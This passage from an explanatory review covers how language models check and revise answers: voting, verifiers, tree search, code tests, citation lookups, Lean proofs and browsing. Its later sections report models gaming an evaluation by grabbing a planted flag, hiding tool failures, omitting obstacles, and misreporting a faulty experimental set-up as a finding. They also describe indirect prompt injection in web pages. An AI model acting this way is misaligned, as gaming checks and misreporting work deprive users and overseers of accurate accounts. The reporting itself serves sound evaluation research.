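Most of the models above are small or date from 2025. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, tested eleven more recent ones on 400 rebus puzzles, where pictures, characters and their arrangement stand for a word or phrase. They compared the first and last answers within each model's visible reasoning, which gives recovery and harm rates like those in the previous section. These are the results for five of the models:

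| Model | First answers right | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2% | 4.0% | 4.1% | +0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 11.8% | 5.3% | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6% | 6.5% | 5.4% | +4.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 22.8% | 5.9% | +8.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 11.9% | 0.0% | +11.4 |

All eleven models gained accuracy by changing their answers, but the puzzles were hard, which favours revision. By the formula in the previous section, a model with Kimi K3's rates would lose accuracy by revising on any task where more than about 69% of its first answers were right. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the limit is about 79%.

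The figures for the GPT and Claude models are uncertain. Their recorded reasoning is probably a summary or a fragment, because it averages 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol and 310 for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with about 19,200 for Kimi K3. The rates also cover only the puzzles where both a first and a last answer were visible.

Models didn't always keep a better interpretation after finding one. ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro found 1,084 improved interpretations of the puzzles and then dropped 653 of them. Guo and colleagues also tried removing the earlier reasoning after a model had noticed a conflict in it. With that reasoning removed, Qwen 3.8 Max kept its wrong answer in 9.1% of cases, down from 47.7%, but it mostly switched to a different wrong answer and reached the right one in only seven of 44 cases, up from five.

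On open-ended tasks, a model has no single right answer to check its work against. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to invent trick questions, explain why the rejected ones had failed, and try again. In 97 of the 120 failures they classified, the same kind of fault recurred, and the reasoning models improved no more than the others.

Agents that can run code have a better record of catching their own mistakes. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote and shared research studies. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 publicly corrected their own claims before publishing, often within hours. The agents could check most of the experiments by running code, so this is evidence about tools as much as about reasoning. It also doesn't show how many false claims went uncorrected.

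The most recent evidence on leading models comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November report from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six models tested, which included the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. The tests didn't measure how often a model corrects itself while reasoning, but a model with that preference is badly placed to judge whether its first attempt needs replacing.

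*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, a pilot in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. It set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. This was a clear sign of a fault in the set-up, but GPT-6 Astra reported the missing answers as a key finding about the other models' abilities.

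## What does searching among several candidate answers add?

Searching among several candidates lets a system use a right answer that the model produces only some of the time. It can't supply an answer the model never produces, and it needs some way to tell right candidates from wrong ones. The two usual methods, majority voting and a fallible verifier, work worst on confident errors, because the wrong answer comes up often and looks plausible.

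### Majority vote

The simplest method, called self-consistency, samples several answers and returns the most common one. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters on five question sets covering mathematics, science, common sense and logic. A single sample was right 47.9% of the time on average, compared with 53.0% for a vote over five samples and 56.2% for a vote over 25.

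A vote works when the right answers agree and the wrong ones scatter, because the right answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even if it gets less than half. But suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers the remaining 30%. One sample is right 30% of the time. In a vote over 25 samples, the right answer beats the leading wrong one only about 24% of the time. That falls to about 10% with 100 samples and under 1% with 400, because adding samples makes the model's most common answer, which is wrong here, more certain to win.

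In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) show how often the most common answer is wrong on hard programming problems. They sampled 512 programs for each problem from Qwen3-8B and kept 28 problems that the model solved sometimes, but less than 70% of the time. Programs rarely match word for word, so they grouped programs that behaved the same way when run. The correct group was the largest for only 10 of the 28 problems, the ones the model solved most often (at least 42.6% of the time). On the other 18, which it solved at most 29.7% of the time, a wrong group was larger than the correct one, so a vote over enough samples would pick a wrong program every time.

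### Letting a verifier choose

In best-of-N selection, the model writes N candidates, a verifier scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. In a weighted vote, each candidate's vote counts in proportion to its score.

When a verifier's scores weight the vote, a right answer in the minority can win, but so can a wrong one. In an example from Fadeeva and colleagues, the question is whether "pink" would be on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It would, since it falls between them alphabetically. Two of the three sampled answers they show are right, so a plain vote gets it right. But the verifier scored the right answers 0.001 and 0.074 and the wrong one 0.416, so the wrong answer won the weighted vote. The verifier apparently gave higher scores to reasoning about whether the words were related in meaning.

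The limit that a fallible verifier sets is easiest to derive for a system that draws candidates one at a time and returns the first one the verifier accepts. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are right. Let the verifier accept right candidates at rate *t* and wrong ones at rate *f*. Each draw then has three possible outcomes:

- The candidate is right and the verifier accepts it, with probability pt.
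- The candidate is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The verifier rejects the candidate, and the system draws again under the same conditions.

The chance that the accepted answer is right is therefore

pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. If 600 of 1,000 candidates are correct, it accepts on average 570 correct and 40 wrong, so an accepted answer is correct 93% of the time. If only 50 are correct, it accepts on average 47.5 correct and 95 wrong, so an accepted answer is correct 33% of the time. Drawing more candidates makes the system more likely to find one the verifier accepts, but it doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be correct.

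By the same formula, if only 5% of candidates are right, a verifier that accepts 95% of right answers can accept no more than about one in 2,000 wrong answers for 99% of its accepted answers to be right. Models judging their own answers are far less selective. In Kumaran and colleagues' trivia experiment, Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. At those rates, with 5% of candidates right, only 7% of accepted answers would be right.

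The formula is still optimistic for confident errors, because it treats the verifier's mistakes as independent. If a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, a verifier that accepts it once will probably accept it every time. For that question *f* is close to 1, whatever its average over all questions. An exact verifier, such as a proof checker, avoids the problem because its *f* is practically zero. The probes described earlier are far from exact, and one that Yuan and colleagues used to choose among 12 solutions did worse than a majority vote.

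Yoshiyama and colleagues also built weak verifiers from small sets of tests, with each set rejecting a chosen share of the wrong programs. One of their problems has a solve rate of 11.1%. By the formula, a set of tests that rejects 75% of wrong programs and no right ones would raise that to only about 33%. In their experiments, drawing more programs helped mainly when the verifier was strong.

Their own method is meant to make right answers more common, rather than to select better among candidates. The model writes easier practice problems related to the target, with tests, and trains on them before attempting the target. They report a gain of 35 percentage points when no verifier is available. But the gain was close to zero on the nine problems that the model had solved at most 10% of the time. The method also needs a separate training run for every problem.

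### When checking is easier than finding

A verifier is most likely to be accurate when checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, using search agents, models that look things up on the web over many steps. One of their questions is to identify a 1992 video game from several clues, including that the fifth game in its series was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game could take dozens of searches, but a few are enough to check a candidate against the clues.

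On such questions, the model GLM-4.5 made an average of 75.3 searches to find an answer and 18.0 to check one. In 32 attempts per question, it found the right answer at least once for 67% of the questions, but a majority vote picked the right answer for only 40.8%, so choosing among the candidate answers was a large part of the problem.

Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of spending more on the search. Starting from a vote over eight attempts, which scored 35.7%, they could add 24 more attempts or have the same model check the eight answers it already had:

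| Method | Accuracy | Extra searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 8 attempts | 35.7% | none |
| Vote over 32 attempts | 40.8% | about 560 |
| Vote over 8 attempts, weighted by the checks | 45% | about 100 |

The test had only 100 questions, so the gap between the last two rows is about four questions. But a second model, K2, showed the same pattern. Checking raised its score from about 10% to 18% with 77 extra searches, while more voting reached 15.2% with about 370.

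Whether checking an answer takes much less searching than finding one depends on the task. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, K2 needed almost as many searches to check an answer (5.8) as to find one (6.2). A model that is good at finding answers may also be bad at checking them. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model built for long searches, was a poor checker, so Zeng and colleagues had GLM-4.5 check its answers. The combination scored 69%, compared with 43% for Tongyi alone.

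### Why the highest score can belong to a wrong answer

Best-of-N picks the answer with the highest score, but the verifier may have scored that answer too highly by mistake. The formula above doesn't account for this.

Suppose 60% of a model's candidates are right and score 0.9, and 39% are wrong and score 0.2. The last 1% are also wrong, but they contain something that fools the verifier, and they score 0.99. The system returns a right answer only if it draws at least one right candidate and none of the deceptive ones. The chance of that is 0.99ᴺ − 0.39ᴺ:

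| Candidates (N) | Chance that the top-scoring one is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |

Extra candidates help at first because they make it likely that at least one is right. After that, they mostly add chances to draw a deceptive one. With this same verifier, a system that accepted the first candidate scoring above 0.5 would be right 98% of the time, however many candidates it could draw. Researchers call this damage from extra candidates over-optimisation. It occurs when wrong answers are over-represented at the very top of the scale, and a fluent, plausible, confident error is likely to score there. If the errors in the scores were small and equally common among right and wrong answers, drawing more candidates would still help.

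### Scoring partial solutions

The methods so far require complete answers. A process verifier scores a solution while it is still unfinished, so a system can abandon a bad start early. Beam search is the simplest way to use one. The model proposes several next steps for each partial solution, the verifier scores the results, and the system keeps only the best few and repeats the process.

One of Fadeeva and colleagues' problems shows how this redirects the model. A hexagon inscribed in a circle of radius 5 has four sides of length 6 and two other sides of equal length, and the task is to find that length. The tree here joins two of the solutions they print and keeps one partial solution at a time:

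1. The model writes that each side of length 6 spans the same angle θ at the centre of the circle.
2. It proposes two continuations. Branch A says that the four equal angles make up half the circle, so 4θ = 180°. Branch B calls the angle of each remaining side φ and writes 4θ + 2φ = 360°.
3. The verifier scores the step in branch A at 0.18 and the step in branch B at 0.96, so the system drops A.
4. The model continues from B. It gets φ = 180° − 2θ, works out cos θ = 7/25 from the known sides, and reaches the right answer, 10 cos θ = 2.8.

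Nothing justified the claim in branch A. If the model had continued from there, it would have treated 4θ = 180° as given and reached about 3.83. Voting and best-of-N compare only finished answers, so the mistake would have reached them as one more wrong answer. Beam search removes the mistake from the text, so later steps can't build on it.

This worked poorly on average, though. Here are some results for the small Qwen model with a 7-billion-parameter process verifier. MATH is a set of competition problems, and the compute figures are estimates in trillions of operations per problem.

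| Method | Average over five sets | MATH | ScienceQA | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 47.9% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 2 |
| Majority vote over 25 | 56.2% | 76.5% | 63.4% | 45 |
| Weighted vote over 25 | 59.4% | 80.5% | 67.0% | 253 |
| Beam search on step correctness | 46.0% | 77.4% | 44.8% | 339 |
| Beam search on expected success | 58.7% | 80.1% | 64.8% | 211 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency | 63.1% | 81.1% | 70.3% | 290 |

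Beam search on step correctness used about 160 times as much computation as a single sample and was slightly less accurate overall. It improved accuracy on MATH, whose training problems were the source of the verifier's training data, but reduced it by 11 points on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions.

Some of that loss occurs because the verifier measures whether a step is correct, and a correct step may not help solve the problem. In one problem about a sequence of numbers, beam search kept writing out further terms, up to the twenty-first, and never started the argument the problem required. Each of those steps scored 1.000 because it was true. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier to estimate how often continuations from a given point reach the right answer. Beam search with this score averaged 58.7%.

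Noise in the scores can also make search worse. On ScienceQA, beam search guided by step-correctness scores got worse once it kept three or more partial solutions and generated the same number of proposals for each. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder mathematics problems, the decline began at around five. Over-optimisation would be expected to produce this pattern, but each test used only 100 questions.

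Their own method uses the scores less aggressively. The model proposes one step at a time, and the system accepts it with probability (V × Q)^α, where V is the score for correctness, Q is the estimated chance of eventual success, and α sets how much to trust the two scores. After five rejections, the system picks one of the rejected steps at random, favouring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions independently this way and takes a majority vote. A poor score makes a step less likely to be accepted but doesn't rule it out, and a single overrated step can't affect all five solutions.

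To test this, Fadeeva and colleagues added random noise to the verifier's scores before the search used them. Accuracy generally fell for every method that relied on the scores. Their own method lost comparatively little accuracy, most clearly on ScienceQA, where beam search lost much more.

The method's 6.9-point lead over a plain vote among 25 answers is less impressive because the method used over six times the computation, mostly to run the verifier. Its mathematical guarantee of sampling in the right proportions covers only steps accepted within five proposals. At the best setting of α, 67% of steps exceeded that limit, so the guarantee explains little of the result.

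### Going back up the tree

Unlike beam search, Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method by Yao and colleagues, can return to a branch it has dropped. The model proposes several next steps, or "thoughts", and rates each partial solution itself. A program either keeps the best few at each level, much as in beam search, or follows one branch until its rating falls too low and then goes back to try another. In the Game of 24, for example, a branch that leaves only two fives cannot reach 24, because they can make only 25, 10, 1 or 0, so the program can abandon it and return to an earlier choice.

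Monte Carlo tree search, which became famous through game-playing programs, decides where to look next by keeping statistics. Each round has four steps. The program walks down the tree to a promising partial solution, adds a new step there, estimates how good the result is (often by finishing the solution and scoring it), and then updates the average score of every node on the way back up. A common rule for the walk down is to choose the branch with the highest value of

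average score + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

where *N* is the number of visits to the parent node, *n* the number of visits to the branch, and *c* a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose the program has visited branch A eight times with an average of 0.6 and branch B twice with an average of 0.5. With c = 1, A gets 1.14 and B gets 1.57, so the program tries B next even though A has the better record. If B keeps scoring badly, its second term shrinks and the search goes back to A. A low early score therefore costs a branch some attention but doesn't end it, as it would in beam search.

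In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put typical gains from these methods at 10% to 40% over a single answer in mathematics and programming, where a system can check final answers reliably. A single answer is a weak baseline for a method that may try up to 128 continuations per problem. They expect smaller gains from tree search where the scores are noisy.

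Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, worked out mathematically how small errors in a process verifier add up. In their example, the model writes a long string of letters in which *a* and *b* should be equally common, but the verifier overrates every partial string that ends in *a*. If it overrates them by 10%, the model picks *a* 52.4% of the time. That is hard to notice in a string of 100 letters. In a string of 10,000, the surplus of *a*s is nearly five standard deviations, so the output looks almost nothing like what it should. (Every string in this example is still valid, so the harm is bias and not error.)

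Their remedy is to backtrack at random, so that low scores later in an answer can correct an overly high score earlier. From any partial answer, the program can add a step or delete the last one. The weight for deleting is the verifier's score for the current partial answer, and the weight for each new step is the model's probability for it times the score of the partial answer it would produce. Suppose the verifier gave a partial answer 0.4, but every possible next step leads to a score of only 0.1. The weights are then 0.4 for deleting and 0.1 in total for adding a step, so the program deletes the last step 80% of the time.

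Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the verifier's errors no longer build up with length if its scores for partial answers are off by at most a constant factor and its scores for finished answers are exact. The number of moves then grows roughly with the cube of the length, whereas drawing and rejecting whole answers can take exponentially many attempts. Requiring exact scores for finished answers is demanding when errors are confident, because the verifier would have to recognise every finished wrong answer.

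The experiments are small. In one, a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for a Python function. Random backtracking brought the spread of lengths closer to the target, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2, but it made no clear difference to the types of data in the tests. Most of the benefits required extra computation.

### A new attempt or a refinement?

A tree can also be made of complete answers, with each branch a revision of the answer above it. The program has to choose between asking for a new answer and refining one it already has. Sakana AI introduced a method in 2025 called adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search (AB-MCTS), which makes this choice at every node. It keeps a running estimate of the score it can expect from each option and of how uncertain that estimate is. It then draws one plausible score at random for each option and follows the highest. If new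 attempts have scored around 0.2 and refinements of the best answer around 0.55, the program will usually refine. After only two or three tries, the estimates are still uncertain, so it will sometimes ask for a new answer instead. As it collects more scores, it settles on whichever option has worked better for that problem.

*Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict which models gain from refinement. It argues that refinement should help a model whose answers are all alike, because further samples from it add little, while a model that tries many different approaches should do better with new attempts. Some mathematics supports this. Suppose the best approach to a problem succeeds 30% of the time, while an average attempt succeeds 10% of the time. If a system can recognise the best approach, it can use up to 70% of its attempts to look for it, refine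 it with the rest, and still be more likely to solve the problem than if it had made only average attempts. But if the model takes that approach in only one attempt out of ten, finding it with 90% certainty takes about 22 attempts, which is possible with a budget of 100 but not with a budget of 16.

Researchers tested eight models on 1,024 very hard mathematics problems, with 16 attempts for each problem. The figures show how often at least one attempt was right. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, give more varied answers.

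| Model | New attempts only | With self-critique and refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B, base | 90.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen-3 4B, instruction-trained | 91.2% | 91.7% |
| OLMo-3 7B, base | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| OLMo-3 7B, instruction-trained | 68.0% | 80.9% |
| Nemotron-3 30B, base | 92.8% | 83.2% |
| Nemotron-3 30B, instruction-trained | 49.9% | 69.4% |

Choraria and colleagues conclude that refinement helps instruction-trained models but not base ones. Four of the six rows clearly fit this conclusion. The exceptions are Qwen's instruction-trained version, which barely changed, and OLMo's base version, which improved. Nemotron's large gain is doubtful because its instruction-trained version often ran out of tokens before finishing an answer.

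The set-up also favours refinement in a way that real use wouldn't, because the program used the answer key to pick out the wrong attempts for refinement, as in some of the early self-correction experiments. A problem also counted as solved if any of the 16 attempts was right. The results are therefore evidence about which search produces a right candidate, but a system would still need a verifier to identify it.

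### Can a model foresee a dead end?

All tree searches depend on judging partial solutions, and the risk of a mistake compounds with each step. If a verifier wrongly rejects a good partial solution 2% of the time at each step, a correct 30-step solution survives with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, distinguish noticing a contradiction that has already surfaced from recognising that a partial solution can't succeed even though nothing in it is wrong yet. In the game of 24, it is easy to see that two fives can't make 24, but with four numbers left, a player may have to try many combinations to learn that none works.

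They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, with about 6 million parameters. The training data were records of a program solving SAT problems, the lists of true-or-false conditions described earlier. A separate program worked out the consequences of each choice and exposed any contradiction, and the model decided whether to continue or go back.

An ordinary transformer's decisions were influenced by how it had reached the current state of a problem, although the right decision depends only on the state itself. When Phua and colleagues gave the model the same state with two different histories, it chose the same action only 71% of the time. They then blocked the model's attention to its earlier decisions. Given only the current state, the modified model solved 93.4% of the problems, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary one. The ordinary model solved 16.5% when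 given its full history.

So a transformer can learn to react to a visible contradiction, but the researchers' attempts to train one to foresee dead ends brought no benefit. They leave this as an open problem and suggest that a model might need to learn from its own searches instead of from another program's records.

Large models may be able to do this even though such small ones failed. Fadeeva and colleagues' second verifier, which has 7 billion parameters, learned something close to foresight. It estimated the chance of success from a partial solution well enough to raise beam search from 46.0% to 58.7%. But a partial solution with a low chance of success may still be the only one that leads to the right answer.

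## What changes when a tool does the checking?

A tool can bring in information that the model lacks, so it can expose an error that the model would make repeatedly. Rereading an answer, or sampling ten more, draws on the same learned associations that produced the first one. If a model wrongly associates Barack Obama's birth with Chicago, a probe may detect nothing unusual, a second pass may confirm the answer, and most new samples may repeat it. A birth record doesn't depend on that association, but the model usually still decides what to look up and how to interpret the result, so a tool check is only partly independent.

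### Draft, call, read, revise

An early form of the loop is *CRITIC* (2023), which works much like *Self-Refine*. The model drafts an answer, critiques it and revises it, and the loop stops when the critique judges the draft correct or the rounds run out. Unlike in *Self-Refine*, the model calls a tool before each critique, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and uses the result to write the critique. The method needs no extra training, because examples in the prompt show the model how to use the tools. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the Varghese case was real, the model had only its own text to go on, and a lookup would have given it outside evidence.

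The stopping rule is a weak point because the model still writes the critique. If the model misreads the tool's result, it can approve an answer that the result contradicts.

### Running code against tests

A program that passes a test has given the expected output for one input. Passing is evidence that it works on other inputs only to the extent that the tests represent them.

Suppose a user asks for a function that recognises leap years, and the model writes one that returns "yes" whenever the year is divisible by 4. The function passes tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024, but it is wrong about 1900 and 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Adding tests might not reveal the error, because the function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099. A test for 1900 would reveal it, but whoever writes that test has to know the rule about centuries. If the model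 writes the tests and has the rule wrong, its test for 1900 will probably require "yes", and the faulty function will pass.

In terms of the precision formula in the previous section, the three original tests accept this wrong program every time, no matter how many wrong programs they reject on average. A failed test is more conclusive because, if the test itself is right, one failure proves that the program has an error.

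A model can also pass a check without doing the task it is meant to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a trial with very hard security exercises, in which a model proves success by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI planted a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, where it was easier to reach but outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, took the planted flag in 53.0% of cases and solved the assigned problem in 0.3%. A check that accepted either flag would have recorded a success rate above 50%. GPT-6 Astra never tried to take the planted flag, and solved 1.3% of the problems. OpenAI chose these exercises for their difficulty and ran them without its production safeguards, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday programming.

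### Looking up sources

A successful lookup establishes that a source exists, but it may not be the source that was cited. In the Mata case, the citation for the fabricated Varghese decision pointed to page 1339 of volume 925, which contains a different, real decision. A program that checked only whether the citation matched a real case would have accepted Varghese. It would also have had to compare the case names to catch the error.

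Neither program would catch a citation to a real case that doesn't support the claim. Suppose the model had cited a real decision on the Montreal Convention as holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the two-year deadline for claims, when the court had ruled that nothing pauses it. The name, volume, page and court would all match. Finding the error requires reading the decision and comparing it with the claim. If a model does the reading, some of the uncertainty the lookup was meant to remove comes back.

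The same problem affects measurements of how much web access helps. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the researchers had models write long factual answers with browsing on and off. The older model o3 then listed the factual claims in each answer, and another run of o3 searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure. LongFact asks for detailed answers about either broad concepts or specific objects such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. The table gives the share of wrong claims, from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*:

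| Model | Browsing | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | on | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o3 | off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o3 | on | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | off | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | on | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5.1% |

Browsing helped most with biographies, where it removed about three quarters of the errors for GPT-5 Thinking and o3 and a larger share for o4-mini. Biographies are full of dates, places and job titles that a model may never have learned well. Browsing helped little on broad concepts, and o4-mini did slightly worse with it, perhaps because the model had already learned most of the material and some pages led it into errors. The model mattered as much as the tool, since GPT-5 Thinking made fewer errors in biographies without the web than o3 did with it.

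These figures depend on o3's judgments, including those of its own answers. If a false claim appears on many websites, the model may copy it and the judge may accept it. For a separate test on real ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI compared its automatic grader with people, and the two agreed on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more of the real errors than the people had.

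On those real prompts, error rates were higher even with browsing on. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims contained an error, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. GPT-5 Thinking's responses averaged 7.2 correct claims, so there was roughly one wrong claim for every three responses. Most of those errors must have been minor, since fewer than one response in twenty had a major one.

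Without web access, models can make errors much more often than the low rates in the table suggest. GPT-5 Thinking gave wrong answers to 40% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do* quotes a report in Nature that GPT-5 without internet access fabricated or muddled 39% of its citations. That was half GPT-4o's rate, but a lawyer who relied on those citations would still find more than a third of them wrong.

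Error rates from different tests are not comparable. In the table above, GPT-5 Thinking's rate without browsing was between 1.1% and 3.7%. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relays Mashable's account of OpenAI's figures, gives an average of 16.8% for the same model. It gives 10.9% for the successor, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and a lower rate when that model can browse.

For its newer models, OpenAI gives less information about what browsing adds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of hard prompts, one of which covered medicine, law and finance. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol when tested on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. Neither comparison separates answers written with web access from those written without it. Newer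 models may know more and so gain less from looking things up, but the published figures can't show whether they do.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives two other figures, but neither appears to measure how often the model's ordinary answers are wrong. Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, which tests how well it can find obscure information on the web. It also scored 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that benchmark appears to count false statements the model makes about its own capabilities.

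### Checking formal proofs

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules. The kernel almost never accepts an invalid proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep one that passes, without the loss of reliability that a more error-prone checker would cause.

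In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures in analysis, so a hidden gap in the proof would have had wide consequences. Specialists can take months to check a long proof by hand. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on October 18 and had a version in Lean, which software can check, the next day. OpenAI published both on October 26.

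The kernel certifies the formal statement that somebody wrote in Lean. Whether this is the statement that people meant is a separate question, and Lean's standard mathematical library provides a simple example of how the two can differ. To avoid special cases, the library gives every division a value, including division by zero, and sets 1/0 to 0. Now take the claim

there is a real number x such that 1/x = 0

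In ordinary mathematics the claim is false, because no number has a reciprocal equal to zero. In Lean, x = 0 satisfies the claim, and the kernel accepts a very short proof. The proof contains no mistake, but a reader who saw only "verified in Lean" would believe something false. Adding the condition that x is not 0 restores the usual meaning, and the claim then has no proof.

People therefore still have to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. This is far less work than reading the proof, though how much less depends on the subject. A formal version of the statement about pairs of primes needs little more than whole numbers and the definition of a prime. A statement about how waves spread involves integrals and measures of smoothness, so a reader has more definitions to check.

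A rejected proof is weak evidence against the statement. The proof may have a real gap, or the model may have made a small error translating correct reasoning into Lean. The error message usually identifies the step that failed, which gives the model something specific to revise.

### Gathering new observations

Tests, documents and axioms can exist before the model answers, but in medicine the deciding fact often isn't recorded until somebody questions the patient or takes a blood sample. A system that can only reread the notes will then stay wrong however carefully it reasons.

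Microsoft's MAI-DxO gathers such facts. The system and a group of physicians worked through simulated versions of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft reported that MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis far more often than the physicians did.

Both sides could ask questions and order tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure what the new observations added. MAI-DxO may have chosen better questions, drawn better conclusions from the same results, or known more about rare diseases. Simulated cases also leave out some of the difficulty of real ones, where patients may forget symptoms and tests cost money, take time and may carry risks.

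An accurate test result can still point to the wrong diagnosis. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients with a certain symptom have a rare disease, and that a test detects 90% of real cases but is also positive for 5% of patients without the disease. It will be positive for 9 patients who have the disease and about 50 who don't, so a patient with a positive result has only about a 15% chance of having it. If earlier questions had narrowed the group to one in which half the patients have the disease, a positive result would raise the chance to about 95%. The same arithmetic applies to a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers. A system that treats the first positive result as conclusive will make confident errors.

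### When the model doesn't use the tool

A model with a search tool may still answer from memory. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but that many requests from other companies' software don't use browsing tools. When a tool is available, the model often decides whether to call it, and a model that is confident in a wrong answer has little reason to search. The surrounding program can make the call itself instead of leaving that choice to the model, for example by looking up every citation before the user sees the answer.

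The tool may also fail without the model admitting it. In its GPT-5 tests, OpenAI gave models tasks that depend on a browsing tool, then disabled the tool or made it return error codes. o3 responded deceptively 61% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 11%. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, o3 responded deceptively 87% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 9%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on impossible tasks of this kind and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

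That progress didn't carry over to every later model. In a 2026 test with an unavailable search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in 77.8% of its final messages, and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%. This test differed from the 2025 one, so the 77.8% doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol was worse than GPT-5 Thinking. The gap between the two newer models also depends on the version of the test. OpenAI found a tenfold difference with the original version, but the figures above come from a later version and imply an almost fiftyfold difference. Both versions left out the standard instructions that OpenAI uses in its products to discourage this behaviour.

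A model may also leave a usable result out of its report. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) covers six cases that OpenAI published in September, in which models hid mistakes and made up data. In Epoch AI's pilot, described earlier, GPT-6 Astra had clear evidence that the set-up was faulty but reported the missing answers as a finding.

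Coding agents have a similar weakness. In OpenAI's tests for misleading statements during coding tasks, the rate was 47% for o3 and 17% for GPT-5 Thinking. The later version of this test, for the 2026 models, explicitly counts false claims that work was verified. An agent's statement that all tests passed is therefore only more generated text, and the system has to take the result from the program that ran the tests.

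### When the page is false or malicious

Some pages are wrong. Others contain instructions that an attacker has planted for a model to find, such as a command to send the user's files to a stranger. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because the page and the user's request both reach the model as text, and the model has to work out which to follow.

In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. An outside company, Gray Swan, tested it with 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool use and computer use. With 15 attempts per scenario, an estimated 8.5% of attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

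The two results for Astra look very different partly because small risks add up over repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks were probably also harder to resist than the average attack in OpenAI's own test.

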